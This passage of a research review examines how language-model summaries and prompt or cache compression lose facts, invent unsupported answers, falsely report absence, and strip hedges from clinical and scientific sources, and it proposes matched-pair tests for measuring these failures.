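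The study's automatic fact-checks also fail to catch true claims that are absent from the source, because they check each claim against outside sources. This avoids penalising useful, accurate background. Human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average on these checks. But the treaty's real name would count in the summary's favour, although four of the study's five prompts told the models not to add anything from outside the source.

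Checking claims against the source alone would catch that addition, and it changed one of the study's results. On SciNews, where the prompt invited explanations of technical terms, human-written summaries scored below the models' average under source-only checking, but their scores recovered when outside evidence also counted.

### From answers to summaries

Question-answering results apply best to summaries written in response to a query. A model that invents a dose when asked for it directly and allowed to decline will probably also invent one when asked to "summarise the medication, including the dose". The effect of giving a model several documents probably applies to summaries too, since *From Single to Multi* found the same pattern there.

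General summaries differ from question answering because a summary can leave out the missing fact without comment. In question answering, a model that doesn't decline nearly always gives some answer, so the rates of explicit abstention (E) and unsupported answers (U) add up to about 1. In summaries, E, U and the rate of silence (S₀) together add up to about 1. Suppose a model gives unsupported answers to 16% of unanswerable questions, and its summaries are silent about the missing fact 80% of the time. U for the summaries could then be anywhere from 0 to 20%. Multiplying 16% by the remaining 20% gives about 3%, but this estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way in a summary as when someone asks. It may not, because a model that mentions the cost of a fire unasked might do so because it has found a figure that looks like the cost.

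These tests also gave models cues to abstain. RefusalBench listed refusal codes, the radiology test had an answerability field, and the short-reasoning study told models that information might be absent. Summarisation prompts rarely include such cues, so E is probably lower in ordinary summaries than in these tests.

A low rate of invented answers per question can still mean a substantial risk per document. If a source leaves five important points open and a summariser independently invents an answer to each one 3% of the time, the chance of at least one invented answer is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

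A tester could compare the two tasks directly by giving a model the same incomplete source twice, once with a question it doesn't answer and once with a plain request for a summary. The tester would then count how often the model declines to answer the question but fills the gap in the summary.

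## When compression itself removes the answer

A compressor can accidentally remove a fact needed to answer a question, as a tester does deliberately when making a matched pair. Suppose a system shortens the complete treaty passage for a reader model and drops the treaty's name. If asked what the treaty was called, the reader model should now decline to answer, even though the source gives the name.

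Here is what the main compression methods might leave of the complete passage.

| Method | What remains for the reader model |
|---|---|
| Deleting tokens from the prompt | "1937 treaty prohibiting hunting right gray whales" |
| Writing a summary | "A 1937 treaty protected two kinds of whale." |
| Evicting entries from the key-value cache | No text, only the model's stored calculations for some of the tokens |

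The key-value cache stores numbers, called keys and values, that a language model calculates for each token it reads. To write the next word, the model uses the keys to find the relevant tokens and takes information from their values. Storing the keys and values means the model doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. But the cache grows with the text, so some systems delete the entries that a scoring rule rates as least important.

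Of these methods, only a written summary can include a note that the source lacks something. Deletion and eviction can only keep or remove tokens, so any explicit abstention has to come from the reader model.

### Deleting words from a prompt

*An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six compression methods with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Five delete words, and the sixth, KiS, rewrites the text. Where a method allowed it, the researchers set it to remove half of the prompt. They checked 120 responses by hand for each kind of task. The table gives the share of responses with at least one hallucination and the average share of hallucinated statements per response.

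| Prompt | Summarisation: responses | Summarisation: statements | Questions on long documents: responses | Questions on long documents: statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 3% | 33% | 8% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 13% | 8% | 27% | 14% |
| LongLLMLingua | 13% | 9% | 24% | 12% |
| KiS | 23% | 12% | 41% | 21% |
| Random deletion | 77% | 42% | 65% | 48% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that every method increased hallucination, which is true of the share of hallucinated statements. But on long documents, three of the methods produced fewer responses with any hallucination than the original prompt did. With 120 responses per method, these reductions could be due to chance, but compression can plausibly help by removing distracting material. LongLLMLingua, which had the lowest rate, uses the question to help choose what to keep.

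The study separates hallucinations caused by altered meaning from those caused by lost information. One of its sample prompts shows how deletion can alter meaning. In the original, a motion detector goes off if "at least one person" is in the room, but the compressed version drops "at least". Given the compressed version, GPT-4o-mini attributed the alarm to two people being in the room at once, although either alone would have set it off.

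Abstention does little to prevent errors when the compressed text still appears to settle the question. It can help when compression loses information, which Zhang and colleagues identify as the main cause of hallucination. They suggest that incomplete sentences prompt the model to fill the gaps with its own content.

When compression deletes words, the damage is at least visible in the text. Claude 3 Haiku described another compressed prompt as incomplete and ungrammatical but still answered the question. The study's hallucination rates don't show whether compression made models decline to answer more often, because correct answers and abstentions both count as free of hallucination.

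### Labelling what survives

Measuring abstention after compression requires knowing whether the evidence survived in each case. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compression-Aware Abstention*, determine this from the list of tokens that a compressor keeps. They use two-step questions from MuSiQue, which supplies a short answer for each step.

One question is who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, and the expected answer is Mike Medavoy. A compressor might keep most of the material about the film and the company but remove the few tokens that name the founder. The remaining text still looks relevant, and in this case the untrained model answered "Kevin Smith".

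For each phrase needed to answer a question, the evidence-survival fraction is

ρ = tokens of the phrase that survive / all tokens of the phrase.

The label depends on the phrase with the lowest ρ. An item counts as answerable if that value is at least 0.8 and unanswerable if it is below 0.3. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari discard anything in between because the right response would be unclear. The typical phrase has three tokens, so its ρ can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The item is then answerable only if all three tokens survive and unanswerable only if none does.

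This works only if the phrases are short. A supporting paragraph has about 100 tokens, and a compressor that keeps half of the text will keep roughly half of those tokens, whether or not they include the founder's name. When the researchers measured survival over whole paragraphs at this retention ratio, all 50 trial items fell into the range they discard.

Even with short phrases, the labels are only a rough guide to whether the text settles the question. GPT-5 judged 400 of the compressed texts, and its agreement with the labels had a kappa of 0.61, excluding 48 texts it called partly sufficient. It found 55 of the 200 texts labelled answerable to be insufficient, but only 14 of the 200 labelled unanswerable to be sufficient.

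In most of the disagreements that the researchers inspected, the compressed text kept the answer but lost the evidence connecting it to the question. For example, the text might still contain "Mike Medavoy" but no longer link him to the company that distributed the film. A model that declined to answer would be right, but its response would be labelled over-abstention. Training on such items may teach a model to pick out a likely name without checking that the text supports it.

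### Training a reader model to decline

Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari used these labels to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They trained it on about 2,600 examples to give the answer when the evidence had survived and a fixed refusal sentence when it had not. In the main test, the model received the surviving tokens as an ordinary prompt. The 463 test cases covered retention ratios from 5% to 80%, and compression had removed the evidence in 366 of them.

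In those 366 cases, confident wrong answers fell from 232 without the adapter to 7 with it. Repeating the whole procedure with Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar drop, from 228 to 10.

The program that counted abstentions searched the first 200 characters of each response for refusal phrases. It may have missed abstentions that the untrained model worded differently, so the figure of 232 may be somewhat too high.

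The test set is also unbalanced, so a model that declined every question would be right in 79% of cases. The paper describes a better shortcut that ignores the text, answering when the retention ratio is 80% and abstaining when it is lower. This rule scores 0.93 on "honest accuracy", the share of cases with a correct answer or a correct abstention. The best adapter, trained on a mixture of three compressors' output, scores 0.86.

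Judging from the case counts, the rule's score of 0.93 appears to treat every answer it gives as correct. If the untrained model had to supply those answers, the rule would score about 0.86, the same as the adapter. Either way, the overall score can't show that the adapter checks for evidence, as Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari acknowledge.

They therefore rely more on results at single retention ratios. When the main compressor, KVzip, kept half of the tokens, the evidence survived in 22 cases and disappeared in 26, so the retention ratio alone was almost no help in predicting whether the evidence had survived. When KVzip kept 80%, the evidence survived in 69 of 73 cases, so that setting is a good test of over-abstention.

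| Model | Honest accuracy, half of tokens kept | Over-abstention, 80% of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44% | 17% |
| Untrained, with an abstention prompt | 54% | 49% |
| Trained on three compressors | 69% | 10% |

The abstention prompt instructed the model to use the refusal sentence if the context lacked enough evidence, and otherwise to answer. With this prompt, at 80% retention, the model declined about half of the questions it should have answered. The same happened with the other compressors. The prompt made the model more reluctant to answer even when the evidence was there.

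The trained model's advantage over prompting is less certain when half of the tokens remain. The advantage averaged 7 points across all the compressors, which could be due to chance. The clearest benefit of training over prompting is that the model declines fewer questions it could have answered.

### Does the model check the evidence?

A trained model could learn to decline whenever a text is short or badly broken. To test this, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari took the 22 answerable cases at half retention and made two versions of each, equal in length. One contained the half of the tokens that KVzip rated most important, and the other the rest. The model answered 14 of the 22 correctly from the first version and declined all 22 from the second.

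This rules out length as the only cue, but the two versions differ in much more than the answer. In a second, more precise experiment, the researchers took all 97 answerable cases and replaced only the tokens of the needed phrases with other tokens from the source. Abstention rose from 16.5% to 56.7%. The model responded to the loss of the phrases, but it still gave an answer in more than 40% of cases.

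The hardest cases seem to be those where compression removes the answer but keeps nearly everything else. At 80% retention, only four of the KVzip cases had lost their evidence, and an adapter trained on KVzip alone answered all four wrongly. The sample is tiny, but a good summary that leaves out a single name is more like these cases than like a text missing 95% of its tokens.

The adapter trained on one compressor had also partly learned what that compressor's deletions look like. In 89 cases, it correctly declined to answer when KVzip had removed the evidence but gave a wrong answer when another compressor, SnapKV, had removed it. Training on three compressors corrected 82 of these. A tester should therefore include at least one compressor that wasn't used in training.

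### Results with a compressed cache

Feeding the surviving tokens back as a prompt is convenient for experiments, but in systems that compress the cache, the model first reads the whole text, then the compressor evicts entries, and the model answers from what is left. Performance was much worse under these conditions. These are the correct answers to the 69 answerable questions at 80% retention.

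| Model | Surviving tokens given as a prompt | Compressed cache |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36 | 1 |
| Trained on three compressors | 45 | 22 |

The adapter in the last cell was trained on compressed caches. Of the remaining 47 questions, it answered 21 wrongly and declined 26.

With the adapter, the model's honest accuracy over the whole test was 0.82, compared with 0.19 for the untrained model and 0.79 for a model that always declined. Only 24 of its roughly 380 successes were correct answers, and the rest were abstentions. The adapter made the model much safer, mostly by making it decline.

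The untrained model failed almost completely, even when the labels counted the evidence as present, which suggests that missing evidence isn't the only problem. The labels may also be less accurate for a cache than for a prompt, because the model computed the remaining entries while the evicted tokens were still available, and those entries may retain some information from the lost phrase.

### Summaries written for a reader model

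A written summary can be fluent even when it has lost the answer, so its grammar won't reveal the loss to the reader model. RECOMP (Xu, Shi and Choi, 2024), an early compressor of this kind, could return an empty summary when the retrieved documents didn't help, which left the reader model to answer from memory. An empty summary avoids passing on distracting text, but it isn't explicit abstention because it doesn't indicate that the documents lack the answer.

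More recent compressors summarise repeatedly while a model searches. *RECON* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts a small summariser between a search tool and the model using it. The summariser condenses the retrieved passages after each search, which shortens the text the searching model reads by 35% overall.

One of the researchers checked 100 of the summaries and found that 14 had lost information in a way that could prevent a correct answer. These summaries dropped names, dates or numbers, or altered compound phrases. People who build unanswerable test items remove largely the same kinds of detail. Because only one person checked 100 summaries, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 8% to 22%.

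The searching model can make up for some losses by searching again. Its average accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.4% in the larger version and from 30.3% to 34.7% in the smaller one. But it also received five passages per search and could search up to five times, up from three of each, so the gains don't show that the losses were harmless.

The summariser learned from examples written by GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to include all key facts relevant to the question, use only the documents, and not answer the question directly. The prompt had no instruction for documents that don't contain the answer, though a summariser trained this way might still report that the answer is missing.

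Summaries can also add unsupported content. *EFFCOMP* (Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2026) compared two compressors that write summaries, RECOMP and CompAct, with its own EffComp, which copies selected sentences from the source. For 7,405 questions, three judge models decided whether the original documents supported the compressed text. The table gives the share they judged unsupported.

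| Judge model | EffComp | CompAct | RECOMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 14% | 19% | 54% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 23% | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 38% | 49% | 56% |
| Average | 25% | 34% | 53% |

EffComp only copies from its source documents, so it can't have invented a quarter of its texts. Some may have become misleading out of context, for instance if "he directed it" was kept without the sentence that identifies "he". But much of the 25% is probably judge error, since GPT-4.1 nano classed 38% of EffComp's texts as contradicting the documents they were copied from. The ranking of the compressors is more trustworthy than the percentages, because all three judges agreed on it.

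One example question is about a 1994 superhero film in which Ben Stein appeared. The retrieved documents place him in *The Mask*, directed by Charles Russell. RECOMP's 20-token summary places him in *The Shadow*, directed by Russell Mulcahy, and the reader model answers "Russell Mulcahy". As with the false sub-agent reports that Yang and colleagues planted, the reader model accurately follows a text that is wrong. Training it to abstain wouldn't help, because the summary gives a clear answer.

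### How a false report of absence spreads

A false report that the answer is absent probably misleads the reader model in the opposite direction, but none of these studies measured that effect.

Suppose the source names the whaling agreement, but the summary replaces the name with "a 1937 treaty that the passage does not name". When asked for the name, the reader model replies that the passage doesn't give it. That is the right response to the summary, and better than guessing, but the system as a whole has over-abstained because the original source contains the answer. Making the reader model better at abstaining would only make it pass on this error more reliably.

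A summary that silently omits a detail does less damage than one that wrongly says the source doesn't contain it. If the summary mentions only "a 1937 treaty", a careful model reading it can report that the summary doesn't name the treaty, which leaves open whether the source does. A model that can search may then check the source. A false report of absence discourages this because it implies that someone has already checked.

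The error can also arise even when no model misdescribes its input. CompAct, for example, reads retrieved documents five at a time and summarises repeatedly. In such a system, an early summary might silently drop the treaty's name. A later step might then add that the name isn't given, which is true of the earlier summary but not of the source.

The refusal sentence in *Compression-Aware Abstention* carries a similar risk. It says that the model can't determine the answer "from the available context", which means the tokens left after compression. A user who supplied the whole document could take this to mean that the document doesn't name the company's founder.

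Unlike the reader model, the system has a record that the text was compressed. It could mention this in the reply, or retry the question with the full text when the model abstains. Retrying would give up some of the savings, but only on the questions the model declined. The system could also insert a marker wherever it removes text, like the placeholders that helped models in AbsenceBench. The marker would show the reader model that text was missing, but not whether that text contained the answer.

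### Testing the compressor as well as the reader

Most of these experiments test how well a model uses compressed text. They don't test whether the compressor will state that the source leaves a question open. Token deletion and cache eviction can't do so, and developers of other compressors usually train them for correct answers. EffComp's training reward is typical. If τ is the retention ratio, the compressor receives

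- 0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − τ) if the reader model answers correctly
- −0.05 × (1 − τ) otherwise.

An abstention by the reader model receives the same reward as a wrong answer. In the training stage that uses this reward, Tungsununtham and colleagues also exclude questions that the reader model can't answer from the full documents. The reader model's prompt specifies an answer of one to five words and doesn't mention declining. These choices make sense for a system meant to answer as many questions as possible, but they give the compressor no training on unanswerable questions.

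A fuller test would compress both halves of a matched pair and record the compressed text and the reader model's reply. The main outcomes for the treaty's name would be as follows.

| Source | Compressed text | Reader model's reply | Cause of any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Gives the name | Declines | Over-abstention by the reader model |
| Complete | Leaves the name out | Declines | Omission by the compressor |
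| Complete | Reports that the name is missing | Declines | False report of absence by the compressor |
| Incomplete | Leaves the name out | Gives a name | Unsupported answer by the reader model |
| Incomplete | Gives a name | Repeats it | Unsupported answer by the compressor |
| Incomplete | Reports that the name is missing | Declines | No error |

In the first three rows, the reader model gives the same reply for three different reasons. A tester who recorded only the reply would count all three as over-abstention by the reader model, and might train it to answer more often. In the second and third rows, that training would replace a justified abstention with a guess.

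## Whether summaries keep the uncertainty stated in the source

A source can also discuss a question without settling it. An X-ray report that lists "possible pneumonia" doesn't settle whether the patient has pneumonia, and neither does one that never mentions the disease. But the first contains information on the question, and a faithful summary should pass it on. Here are five invented summaries of that report.

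| Summary | What happens to the doubt |
|---|---|
| "X-ray: possible pneumonia." | Kept |
| "X-ray: pneumonia." | Replaced by a definite claim |
| "X-ray: no pneumonia." | Replaced by the opposite definite claim |
| "X-ray done on admission." | Omitted along with the finding |
| "The X-ray report does not mention pneumonia." | Replaced by a false report of absence |

A summary can often leave out a point when the source lacks the fact, but leaving out a diagnosis that the source calls possible can do harm. A doctor who reads that a patient may have pneumonia might order another scan, and one who reads that the patient definitely has it might go straight to treatment. If the summary doesn't mention pneumonia, the doctor may do neither.

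### A benchmark of doubt in clinical notes

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often models make such changes. They collected 1,200 documents, 200 of each of six kinds, from hospital discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A program searched them for cues, words that show how firmly the writer commits to a clinical claim, and linked each cue to its target, the condition it describes. In "possible pneumonia", the cue is "possible" and the target is "pneumonia". The program found 9,184 such pairs and sorted them into five levels.

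| Level | Example cues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no", "denies" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely", "probable" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "possible", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Indeterminate | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
| Only something to check | "rule out", "query" | 706 |

The scale has no level for a definite diagnosis, because a diagnosis stated simply as "pneumonia" contains no cue. The first level, which accounts for 35% of the pairs, does not express uncertainty.

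Three models from 2025 (GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) wrote two kinds of summary for every document: a short handoff for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. Each kind had a plain prompt and a guarded one, which told the model to add nothing and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones.

### Omitted findings and lost hedges

The models kept the source's level of uncertainty in 43% to 46% of cases in plain summaries and in 56% to 63% with the guarded prompt. These percentages cover only pairs whose target appears in the summary. Multiplying them by the share of targets that appear gives approximate figures for all pairs in the source.

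| Model and prompt | Target omitted | Level kept | Made definite | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, plain | 47% | 24% | 20% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, guarded | 41% | 33% | 17% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 50% | 23% | 19% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, guarded | 38% | 39% | 15% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain | 45% | 24% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, guarded | 32% | 42% | 17% | 9% |

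The last column includes shifts between levels and a remainder that the paper doesn't explain, since its published categories cover only 90% to 93% of the retained targets.

The plain summaries kept less than a quarter of the pairs at their original level. Omission was the largest loss, but many omissions are harmless, because a handoff summary has to be short and the next clinician may not need to know that the patient denies a cough. Making a doubtful finding definite is a clear error, and the plain summaries did this to 38% to 42% of the targets they retained, or about a fifth of all pairs.

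The guarded prompt reduced both kinds of loss. It also included an instruction to preserve the original level of detail, so the sentence about hedges may not be the only cause of the reduction.

Du and colleagues don't break these results down by level, so the overall rate may overstate how often the models kept real hedges. If negations made up 35% of the retained pairs and the models kept 80% of them, an overall rate of 44% would mean the models kept only about 25% of the hedges.

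BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity between texts, is barely sensitive to the problem. With the guarded prompt, it rose by about 2 points, while the share of retained targets at their original level rose by 12 to 19 points.

### How much the word lists can support

The program finds cues with word lists, so it can give a summary credit for expressing doubt about the wrong fact. Linking each cue to the fact it qualifies removes much of that risk. For example, if a source reads "Possible pneumonia. No fracture." and its summary reads "Pneumonia. Possible fracture.", both contain "possible" once. A simple count finds no difference, but checking each cue against its fact finds two errors. Word lists also suit this task better than they suit a search for missing facts, because the source already contains wording the summary can repeat.

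But the links are sometimes wrong. Two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, reviewed 891 pairs from 90 documents. On average they judged 82% correct, with an inter-rater kappa of 0.61. If the program links "possible" to the wrong condition, a faithful summary can appear to have dropped a hedge.

In the worst case, 18% of the retained pairs are faulty and the program counted all of them as made definite. Plain summaries would then still have made 24% to 29% of the sound pairs definite. With the guarded prompt, the figure would be 7% to 14%. Faulty pairs therefore can't explain the plain-prompt result, but they could account for much of the error that seems to remain with the guarded prompt.

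The reviewers checked the cues and targets but not the levels, and the published lists disagree about some of the levels. The paper's main table gives "concerning for" as an example of "probable", but the full list puts it under "possible". The full list also puts "possible" itself under two levels. A summary that replaces one hedge with a near-synonym could therefore be counted as changing the level.

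The paper explains how the program finds a target in the model's output, but not how it identifies the level of doubt there. If it uses the same lists, it would count "your doctors are not sure whether you have pneumonia" as a definite diagnosis. This could partly explain why the patient versions did worse than the summaries. With the plain prompt, the patient versions kept the level of doubt for only 34% to 39% of retained targets.

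In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Flash read 500 short snippets and classified the level of doubt about a named target in each. It was right 78% of the time and had the most difficulty with "possible". Du and colleagues infer that models can recognise doubt but don't prioritise keeping it in summaries. That is plausible, though a snippet with one named target is much easier to judge than a whole document.

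### Measuring doubt without a fixed list

In *Aligning Uncertainty*, Kolagar and Zarcone (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise 150 online articles and to label expressions of uncertainty in the articles and summaries. For each labelled passage in a summary, a program found the most similar section of the article and checked whether it contained the same type of uncertainty. The program found a match for 67% of the labels in the summaries. The summaries preserved 49% of the labels in the matched sections.

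These figures are hard to interpret. The types describe the kind of uncertainty, such as a belief or a condition, but not its strength, so a summary that replaced "might" with "probably" could count as a match. A section with several types of uncertainty automatically scored zero. GPT-4's labels were also unreliable. Their accuracy was 59% at first and about 80% on two new articles after experts helped refine the method.

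Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, instead had a judge model compare each source with its rewritten version and decide which expressed more certainty. They didn't tell the model which text was the original, and they showed it each pair in both orders. On 240 pairs, its verdicts correlated better with the average of 129 people's ratings (0.47) than a typical person's ratings did (0.34). The people agreed only weakly with one another, so judgements about the smaller shifts are partly subjective.

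When five models rewrote single sentences, they changed the certainty of 38% to 75% of scientific findings and 13% to 38% of radiology sentences, depending on the model and task. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. They raised it in roughly 25% to 30% of radiology sentences that originally expressed low certainty, compared with the 38% to 45% of retained targets that became definite in the clinical benchmark with plain prompts.

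The rates were much lower when the models worked on whole documents. When the models summarised or rewrote academic abstracts, 15% to 25% of the matched claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In radiology reports, 2% to 5% of the matched sentences changed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the clinical benchmark, because the benchmark counted only statements with a cue, and many sentences in a radiology report contain no hedge. The method for whole documents also has not been fully checked against human judgment.

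Larger models don't reliably preserve the source's certainty better than smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of scientific findings when rewriting them as news, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On radiology sentences, the rates were 27% and 29%. GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version at rewriting findings as news.

Repeated rewriting can remove more of the uncertainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of radiology sentences in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. A system that summarises its own summaries could gradually lose medical hedges in the same way.

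### Conclusions broader than the research

A summary can also overstate a finding by extending it from the patients in one trial to patients in general. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. The newest models dated from early 2025.

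A text counted as generalised if its conclusions described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense, or recommended an action. The study didn't assess whether the scientists' own generalisations were justified. The shares of generalised texts below are for 100 medical abstracts.

| Text | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
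| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The study reports its main results as odds ratios, where the odds of an outcome with probability p are p / (1 − p). Across all models, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. The odds ratio was 9 for ChatGPT-4o and 39 for Llama 3.3.

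In the table, Llama's share of generalised conclusions is about 4.5 times that of the originals, not 39 times, because 39 is an odds ratio. The odds rise from 0.25 to 8.1, a ratio of about 32. The published 39 comes from a statistical model that also allows for differences in prompt and temperature.

Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries of the 100 full articles, written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 versions and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The gap might have been smaller with summaries by press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate.

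A summary can be generalised without being misleading. Changing "surgery was associated with less cancer" to "surgery is associated with less cancer" counts as a broader claim, though many readers would hardly notice the difference. In every condition, the number of the older models' summaries that became generalised equals the number that moved from past to present tense, so much of the coding may have depended on tense.

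Other examples are more serious. One trial found that dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, and left out the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

A search for lost hedges would miss many of these cases, because the broader claims often included words such as "suggests" or "may". One possible cause is that models overrate sweeping claims. *Generics in science communication* (2026) supports this idea, reporting that models rated scientific generalisations higher than either laypeople or experts did.

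### Instructions and temperature

In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved.

More specific instructions have worked better. The guarded prompt in the clinical benchmark named the error to avoid and helped all three models. Belem and colleagues added instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the level of certainty. Together, these instructions lowered the share of altered scientific findings from 51% to 40% in paraphrases and from 64% to 42% in news versions. The instruction on certainty mainly balanced increases in certainty with decreases, so the average bias nearly disappeared, but about 40% of the individual texts still changed.

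The evidence on temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, is mixed. Peters and Chin-Yee found the odds of a generalised conclusion 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at temperature 0. The studies used different models and measured different errors, but a low temperature isn't a reliable fix. The models in the clinical benchmark all ran at temperature 0 and, if the estimate above is roughly right, still dropped most of the hedges in their sources.

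### Doubt that no single source expresses

When a summary covers several documents, a question may be unsettled because the sources disagree, even if each is confident. A program then can't find the uncertainty by searching the sources for hedges. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied this problem in long reports by seven current systems. For each main conclusion in a report, one model searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge then scored the conclusion for overstatement, from 1 (none) to 5.

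On the largest of four question sets, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially overstated (a score of 3 or more), compared with 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. The search for contrary evidence included successful alternatives to whatever the report favoured, so the standard may be stricter than an ordinary reader's. Some systems also cited pages they hadn't opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, so some overstatement may come from evidence it never saw.

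### Pairs that differ only in a hedge

A matched pair of source texts can show whether a summary's wording depends on the doubt in the source. For example, one version of a clinical note contains "possible pneumonia" and the other "pneumonia". The tester summarises both with the same prompt and compares the summaries.

| Summary of "possible pneumonia" | Summary of "pneumonia" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
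| Possible pneumonia | Pneumonia | The summary follows the source |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | The model removes the hedge |
| Possible pneumonia | Possible pneumonia | The model hedges either way |
| No mention | Pneumonia | The model may omit the finding because it is doubtful |
| No mention | No mention | The pair reveals nothing about hedging |

A test that used only the hedged note would give full marks to a model that writes "possible" before every diagnosis. It also couldn't distinguish the last two rows, which the clinical benchmark counts together as omitted targets. As with missing facts, the tester needs several summaries of each version.

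Belem and colleagues have already built pairs of findings that differ in certainty. They used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to write more certain and less certain versions of 400 scientific findings, typically by changing two to four words. Three of the researchers labelled a sample of 150 and agreed fairly well on the direction of the change, with an overall kappa of 0.68. The team used the pairs to test measures of certainty, not summarisers. One older classifier detected the less certain versions, but its scores hardly changed for the more certain ones. It scored one finding 0.997 with "suggested" and 0.999 with "strongly support". A tester could give the same pairs to a summariser, though single sentences leave little to summarise.

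Longer sources need more careful editing because the tester has to change every reference to the doubt. If a note lists "possible pneumonia" and later includes an order for a repeat X-ray "to confirm pneumonia", changing only the first phrase creates a contradiction. A definite diagnosis is also more important than a possible one, so a short summary might reasonably include only the definite one.

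Summaries can express doubt in many ways, so a judge model is better suited to scoring them than a list of words. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) contains suitable questions, such as whether a summary drops words like "may" and so overstates a conclusion. For a matched pair, the judge can record whether the summary describes the condition as present, doubtful or absent, or doesn't mention it.

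Adding a third version of the note, with the finding deleted, would test both kinds of underdetermination together. A faithful summary would report pneumonia for the first version, possible pneumonia for the second, and nothing about pneumonia for the third. In a summary of the third version, "no pneumonia" would be an unsupported answer, because a note that never mentions the disease doesn't rule it out.
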